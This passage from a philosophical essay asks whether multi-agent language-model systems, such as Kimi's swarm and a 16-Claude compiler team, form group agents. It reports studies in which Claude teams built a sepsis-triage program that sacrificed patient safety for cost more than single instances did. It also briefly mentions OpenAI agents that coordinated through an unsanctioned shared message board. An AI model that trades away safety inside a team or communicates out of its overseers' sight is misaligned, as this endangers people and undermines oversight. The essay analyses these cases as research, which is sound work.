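| GSM8K (mathematics) | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP (questions) | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

Most of the differences are small, but AFlow lost 3.7 points on HotpotQA. The single instance was usually cheaper. AFlow's estimated cost on HotpotQA fell from $1.44 to $0.53, assuming the computer never has to reprocess earlier text.

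Unlike the single instance in the proof, the one in these experiments sees more of the conversation than the separate instances do. When Xu and colleagues ran AFlow on another model, Qwen-3 8B, the single instance read 3,269 tokens on average instead of 2,302, and its HumanEval score rose from 86.8 to 90.5. The extra text seems to have helped there but may have been a distraction on HotpotQA.

### What equal performance proves

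If one instance does as well as a team, the team's performance doesn't depend on having separate instances. In Fan and colleagues' terms, the team's collaboration gain is about 1. We still can't tell from this how many agents there are, because one accountant and a firm of three can produce the same tax return.

The proof is more informative than the scores. When its conditions hold, the two versions differ only in whether the computer keeps its earlier calculations or starts each call afresh. That difference seems irrelevant to how many agents there are, so counting calls to a model is a poor way to count agents. But the proof doesn't show that there is only one agent. Someone who thinks that a solver and a reviewer are two agents could say that one conversation contains both, just as one computer can run two programs.

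Kimi's swarm also differs in kind from Xu and colleagues' teams, in which a program decides which role comes next. Kimi's planner decides as it goes, and its subagents work at the same time in separate context windows and pass on only their results. To imitate the 32 subagents faithfully, a single instance would have to forget each recording before watching the next. An instance that remembered all 24 hours might build a better page, but it would not be imitating the swarm faithfully.

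### Unity as an achievement

The philosopher Carol Rovane counts agents by their rational points of view, rather than by their bodies or brains. A rational point of view consists of the thoughts that together form the proper basis of an agent's deliberation. Deliberating from a single point of view means taking all these thoughts into account and trying to resolve conflicts between them. Rovane thinks that nobody has this unity by nature, and that it always takes effort and will.

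A human being can achieve rational unity over a whole life, but groups and parts of human beings can also achieve rational unity. A civil servant might reason at work entirely from her ministry's aims and evidence, setting aside her own politics. Some of the thoughts in her head then belong to the ministry's point of view, and the rest may form a smaller one of her own. Rovane holds that when a group becomes unified in this way, its members typically stop being unified over their whole lives. She therefore objects to List and Pettit for accepting real group agents while also treating each human being as a natural person.

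On this view, neither one set of weights nor 42 context windows determines how many agents there are. Two strangers' conversations with Kimi K2.5 use the same weights, but what happens in one doesn't affect the other, so they don't share a point of view. The instances in the video game demonstration all contribute to one timeline. If the system works to make their findings fit together, those findings can belong to one point of view spread over many context windows. The swarm would then be one agent made up of many instances, with subagents that watch the recordings and a planner that does most of the reconciling.

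The instances wouldn't need to run on the same model to achieve unity, since Rovane's groups consist of very different people. But a shared model might make unity easier, because the instances start with the same general knowledge and reason in similar ways.

### When copies disagree

Subagents with separate contexts can hold conflicting beliefs at the same time. Suppose the subagent with the seventh recording concludes that the character finished at level 40, while the subagent with the eighth concludes that it started at level 38. Suppose also that levels never go down in this game, so one of them is wrong. Neither can detect the conflict, because Moonshot keeps their working memories separate. It is hard to see how a single agent could believe both conclusions.

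But people can be inconsistent too. A man may know that his flight leaves on Tuesday and still agree to have lunch with a friend that day. He is one agent because he will try to resolve the conflict once he notices it. The swarm can do something similar, since the planner can have the recordings checked again when it reads the two files.

The mistaken subagent's case is less like a change of mind. In Moonshot's design, a subagent returns a single message when it finishes. If the planner gives another task to a subagent of the same name, the software appears to launch a new instance with the same instructions. The instance that reported level 38 never receives a correction. The planner stops relying on its report, as a historian would with an unreliable witness. The planner therefore does almost all the work of reaching a consistent view, so the system is better described as one agent with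 instruments than as one agent with many parts. The choice would be closer if subagents stayed in the run, saw one another's evidence and revised their own conclusions.

### Changing the planner or the subagents

In the demonstration, the planner read the subagents' files before it built the page, so the claims on the page reduce to the planner's, as they would in a standard run of Research. If all the instances are one agent, this reduction no longer means that one member rules the others, because there are no other members.

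As in Research, a subagent can settle a fact that it alone investigates, but its influence on questions about all the recordings depends on the size of the swarm. Suppose the user asks whether a rare opponent appears anywhere, and the planner answers yes if any subagent reports it. Each subagent has an independent 2% chance of doing so. A subagent's report then changes the answer only if all the others are negative. With 32 subagents, each one's influence is $0.98^{31}$, or about 0.53, and it falls to 0.14 with 100 and 0.002 with 300.

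Replacing the planner with a copy would change little, as in Research, but replacing it with a version that had not learned to delegate could leave no swarm, because that planner might pursue the user's goal by doing all the work itself. Kimi also warns that K3's output may become highly unstable if it takes over a session that another model began.

A subagent's model can't always do the planner's job, either. In an experiment in *SwarmResearch* (2026), the planner only chose which earlier solution the next subagent should build on, and it could not suggest ideas or write instructions. The subagents ran on MiniMax-M2.5, which struggled even with this limited form of planning, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as the planner. The subagents came up with all the new ideas, although the planner decided which ones to pursue.

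During a run, treating Kimi's whole swarm as one agent gives worse predictions than treating only the planner as an agent. If the whole swarm were one agent, we would expect it to know that the character had reached level 40 as soon as one subagent saw it, but the planner can't act on this until it reads the file. The subagents' habits may help explain why the planner gives the instructions it does, but this explanation is still about what the planner learned and doesn't require attributing further beliefs or goals to the swarm.

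## AI teams with a shared record and no planner

In Anthropic's Research system and Kimi's swarm, the planner's conclusions become the system's conclusions. This is the main reason to describe each system as one agent using tools. If the planner is all that keeps such a system from being a group agent, a team without a planner should be a better candidate for group agency. In some teams of language models, the instances share a record of the work and none directs the others.

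### Sixteen instances and one repository

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic by the researcher Nicholas Carlini. He had 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates a program that people can read into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini wanted this one to be able to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

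The instances shared a repository, which is a store of a program's files that also records every change. Each instance had its own copy and repeated the same cycle:

1. It claims a task by writing a small text file in a folder of current tasks. If two instances claim the same task, the repository software accepts the first claim and the second instance has to choose something else.
2. It does the work in its own copy, brings in whatever the others have changed in the meantime and resolves any conflicts.
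3. It sends its changes to the shared repository and deletes its claim.
4. A short program starts a new session in its place, with an empty context window.

Carlini calls this approach "agent teams", but unlike the Claude Code feature of the same name, it has no lead. The instances had no other way to message each other and no set process for managing high-level goals. Each usually took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. Carlini had told the instances to keep notes in the repository up to date, and new sessions learned about the project from these notes. When an instance was stuck on a bug, it often left a list of failed approaches.

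In two weeks, the team wrote a 100,000-line compiler, using nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three families of processors, and it passed 99% of the tests in most standard collections. It could not fully replace GCC, an established compiler. It relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on some processors, and its programs ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with GCC's optimizations turned off. Chris Lattner, who has built several well-known compilers, reviewed the code. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Lattner was generally impressed and thought that design and stewardship matter more as AI automates the writing of code.

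### The goal, the tests and the kernel

Carlini did much of the design and stewardship in this project. He set the goal, specified parts of the design and wrote the tests. He found that the tests had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise Claude would solve the wrong problem. When new features began to break old ones, he added automatic checks to prevent this. He also gave some instances special jobs, such as merging duplicate code or criticizing the design.

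Carlini therefore resembles the sole owner of the shipping company. As with that company, Huebner's first principle as worded rules out a collective mind, but Blomberg's interpretation of it may not, because Carlini did little of the detailed thinking.

The team also behaved somewhat like Pettit's robot. When a test fails, some instance notices it, claims it and tries different remedies until the test passes, much as the robot responds to a bottle on its side. The instances could read about the whole project in the shared notes, so they also meet Pettit's condition that members foresee what they are contributing to.

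The resemblance ended when the team started on the Linux kernel. The instances had spread out naturally across hundreds of separate tests, but the kernel was one large task. Every instance ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so 16 instances achieved no more than one. Carlini solved this with a new testing program, which compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the team's compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was in the files the team's compiler had handled. Different instances could then find bugs in different files and work in parallel again.

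A group with a common procedure for making plans could itself have noticed the duplication and divided up the kernel. Hutchins's sailors found a new division of labour after their gyrocompass failed, but the instances apparently did not, although they could have proposed one in their shared notes. A more capable model might do so. The team would then have a common plan without a permanent planner, which would give it a much better claim to be a group agent than this team had.

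### Teams that act differently from a single instance

If a team has attitudes of its own, they may differ from those of its members. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of Claude instances with single instances of the same model to see whether alignment, the safe and honest behaviour that developers train into a model, carries over to a team.

In these teams, a scripted orchestrator delivers tasks and messages and wakes idle instances when something arrives for them. The script makes no decisions about the work, but the standard programming team still has a planner, an instance that acts as project manager and divides the task among eight coders. The coders can't message one another. Unlike the lead in Research, the manager doesn't write the result. It can read the shared files but has no tools for editing them.

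In one task, the team builds a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program should catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 have sepsis, so the program has to treat at least 27 people. Even if it makes no unnecessary treatments, the average cost in dollars is

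$$\frac{27 \times 4000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = 1445.$$

A program that stays within the budget can treat at most 14 patients, so it catches at most half the cases. Its builder has to give up some safety or some savings.

The second task is to build a program that recommends news articles. The safety score is the proportion of the program's top 50 articles that are not misinformation, and the business score depends on how many views those articles attract. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the team's average safety score and that of a single instance.

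| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 | −15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −14 |

Alignment did not reliably carry over, and the size of a model's gap on one task did not predict its gap on the other. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on sepsis and the smallest on news.

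Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. They used a language model to check the records of each run for three behaviours: testing the complete program, finding that it missed patients, and trying to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single instances. Across the five models, a single instance scored 24 points higher than a team, but only 4 points higher after adjusting for these behaviours. This doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the experimenters observed them rather than assigning them. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the difference.

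Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification and put one coder in charge of safety, with authority to change any file. That coder then had much of the control over safety that a single instance has over the whole task.

The problem also appeared in a team without managers. In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some of them for ethically doubtful clients. One team had eleven agents and no hierarchy. Its members exchanged messages while a communications director updated the text. The other had twelve agents, including a partner who delegated through four managers. A language model rated how ethical each proposal was on a scale from 1 to 7. With Opus 4.7 and instructions that stressed business, the flat team scored 0.81 below a single instance and the hierarchical team 0.95 below. Many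 single-instance runs lacked ratings, however, and in the four scenarios with complete data the gap was 0.68 for the flat team and 0.51 for the hierarchical team. Both teams therefore did worse than a single instance, but it is uncertain which did worst.

### Why the gap does not establish a group agent

These results count against reducing a team to one of its members. Someone who knew only how Mythos Preview handles the sepsis task alone would badly mispredict what a team of its instances builds. The single instance in the comparison is not a member of the team, so the team's coders could in principle have held different views from it. But a coder with one module to write may have no view on how to balance lives against costs. If none of the coders has such a view, the team's apparent choice can't be reduced to any member's attitude.

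It doesn't follow that the team made the choice. Suppose eight people leave an office, each assuming that someone else will lock the door. None of them wanted the door left open, and it would be strange to say that the group did. The sepsis program may likewise balance safety against cost in a way that nobody chose, either individually or together.

If the balance were the team's own goal, we would expect the team to maintain it. Suppose one coder's module made the program discharge more patients. A team that aimed at a particular balance would notice the change and adjust the other modules to restore it. We could look for such corrections with the causal test, by intervening on one member and watching the rest. Diffusion of responsibility suggests these corrections would be rare, since teams that never run the complete program can't see what balance it produces.

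### What a central planner changes

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares five ways of organizing language models. It tests nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, with the same total budget for each arrangement.

| System | Organization | Average success | Error spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 1.0 |
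| Independent | Agents work apart, and their answers are simply joined | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | Agents debate until they reach a consensus | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralized | A planner assigns and checks the work | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | A planner, plus some messages between the others | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The last column estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, relative to a single agent. Independent teams fail 63.0% of the time on average and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2, so the column doesn't mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often. Error spread did not significantly predict performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the systems. The planner's checks seem to limit the spread of errors, but the averages show no overall advantage for a planner-led team over one that debates.

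The type of task mattered far more. In financial analysis, one agent can read company filings while another follows the news, and a centralized team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object. A centralized team split the work among three agents, which found the recipe, checked the materials and made the object, although only the last job needed its own agent. The centralized team's success rate was 50.3% lower than a single agent's, and an independent team's was 70.0% lower.

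Because the budgets were equal, these results approximate the collaboration gain that Fan and colleagues propose, which is about 1.8 for the centralized team in finance and 0.5 in planning. The planner has the same authority in both tasks, so the team can hardly be a group agent in finance but one agent using tools in planning.

A planner has more effect on where the answer comes from. The decentralized team is the closest of the five to a committee, because its members debate and none can impose an answer. If such a team voted separately on many connected questions, it could contradict itself as the three judges did. A consistent planner avoids this as a dictator does, by deciding all the answers itself. The planner need not contribute most to the quality of those answers. When Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models on a web-browsing task, centralized teams did better with strong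 subagents under a weak planner than with weak subagents under a strong one.

### Measuring coordination

A shared record doesn't show whether the agents using it form an integrated group or merely read the same messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report from the research organization METR, describes OpenAI agents that coordinated in July 2026 through an unsanctioned shared message board. A summary with the same title (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents at about 1,200, each in a separate sandbox (an isolated computing environment).

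In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Christoph Riedl looks for integration in a much simpler setting. Ten agents each propose a whole number, and the total has to match a hidden target. They can't communicate and don't know how many others there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

Suppose the target is 70 and all ten agents guess 10, for a total of 100. If each then lowers its guess by 5, the total falls to 50. If each raises it again by 5, the total returns to 100. They could reach the target if six agents lowered their guesses by 5 and the other four kept theirs, but this requires the agents to behave differently from one another.

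Riedl looks for synergy, which is information that the members provide together but not separately. One of his measures is

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}).$$

Here $V_t$ describes the whole group at time $t$, such as how far its total is from the target, and $X_{k,t}$ is what member $k$ does at that time. $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A positive $S$ means that the group's current state gives more information about its next state than the members' actions do when the information from each is measured separately and added up.

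For example, suppose two people each raise a hand or keep it down at random, except that the number of raised hands is always odd or always even. An observer who knows whether the number is odd in this round also knows whether it will be odd in the next, which is 1 bit of information. Seeing only one person's hand tells the observer nothing about this, so $S = 1$.

Under a strict dictatorship, $S$ can never be positive. If member 1 is the dictator, $V_t$ equals $X_{1,t}$, so the first term cancels against member 1's part of the sum, leaving only the other members' parts, which the formula subtracts. A positive score therefore rules out a strict dictator, but not a planner that consults others and then decides alone. If such a planner reports whether two subagents agree, the report may be unpredictable from either subagent's answer alone, so the score can be positive even though only the planner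 draws the conclusion.

Riedl ran 600 games with GPT-4.1 under three sets of instructions. Some agents received only the rules, some also received a personality, and some received a personality and advice to think about what the others might do. He found signs of synergy under all three, but only the advice to think about others produced stable coordination around the group's total. That advice did not significantly raise the success rate. Synergy predicted success only together with redundancy, or overlap in the information that agents provide. Riedl interprets redundancy as alignment on a common goal.

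The evidence for synergy comes from combining many games. On the measure above, the combined result was highly significant, but only about 3.5% of individual games passed a test that 5% should pass by chance. Developers often claim that a team is more than the sum of its parts because it outperforms a single agent. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) cites Riedl's work as a way to test such claims. Riedl cautions that synergy doesn't imply sophisticated thought, since even simple contagion processes can produce it.

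### Traffic jams, honeybees and simple rules

Huebner's second principle forbids ascribing mental states to a group whose behaviour, in the words Blomberg quotes, "bubbles up from simple rules governing the behavior of individuals". For example, a traffic jam can move backwards along a motorway while every car moves forwards. Drivers who brake when the car in front brakes are enough to explain this, so there is no reason to ascribe a goal to the jam.

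Honeybees make the principle harder to apply. Each bee seems to follow fairly simple rules, yet Blomberg notes that Huebner's theory counts honeybee colonies as cognitive systems. The difference from a traffic jam may be that bees use one another's dances as information about where food is, while drivers don't use the jam's shape to find anything. On this reading, simple rules exclude a collective mind only if they can explain the behaviour without treating anything in the group as a representation.

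The principle seems to apply to the sepsis teams' low safety scores. The individual coders are sophisticated, but if each follows the simple rule "finish your own module", nobody may check the whole program. This could explain the scores without a collective decision to let patients die.

Simple rules explain only part of what the compiler team did. The rule "take a task that nobody has claimed" explains why the instances spread out over the failing tests, and why they got stuck on the kernel, which offered them only one task. We therefore shouldn't ascribe to the team an intention to divide the work in a particular way. Simple rules don't explain the compiler itself, because each instance had to read other instances' code, diagnose faults and design fixes. But Huebner's third principle probably rules out a collective mind here too, since writing and repairing a compiler is the same kind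 of work that each instance does alone.

### A team with no deciding member

No instance's attitudes were the compiler team's attitudes on every question. The instances shared an overall goal, but it came from Carlini rather than from any one of them. Each technical decision came from whichever instance made the last change that survived. Instances often wrote new code for something the program could already do, so their decisions did not always fit together. The instance that merged duplicate code did some of the reconciling that Rovane requires of a single point of view, although Carlini had assigned it that job.

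One instance could have very little influence on whether the team did something but great influence on how the team did it. Suppose each of the 16 instances would take up a certain failing test within a day with probability 0.2, independently of the others. One instance's choice then affects whether the team takes up the test that day only if none of the other 15 would, which has probability $0.8^{15}$, or about 0.035. But the instance that claims the task can decide alone how to fix the fault, and its solution stays until another instance changes it.

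The team had no deciding member, and new sessions constantly replaced its ordinary members, about nine times a day each if all 16 ran throughout the two weeks. The goal survived because every session read the same instructions, which is weak evidence that the goal belonged to the team. The code is better evidence, because Carlini's checks made it hard for a new session to discard features that earlier ones had built, whereas a new lead in Research could discard the saved plan. A new session had to keep those features working even if it would have designed the compiler differently, much as a new queen has to honour a treaty that she can't cancel alone.

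Treating the team as one agent that wants the tests to pass lets an observer predict, without knowing which instance will do the work, that the team will fix a fault. The same prediction would hold for a single instance in the same loop, though the fix would take longer. On the kernel, this view would have given the wrong prediction, because all 16 instances worked on the same bug. A single agent directing 16 instances would not have done that, but an observer who considered what each instance could see would have expected it.
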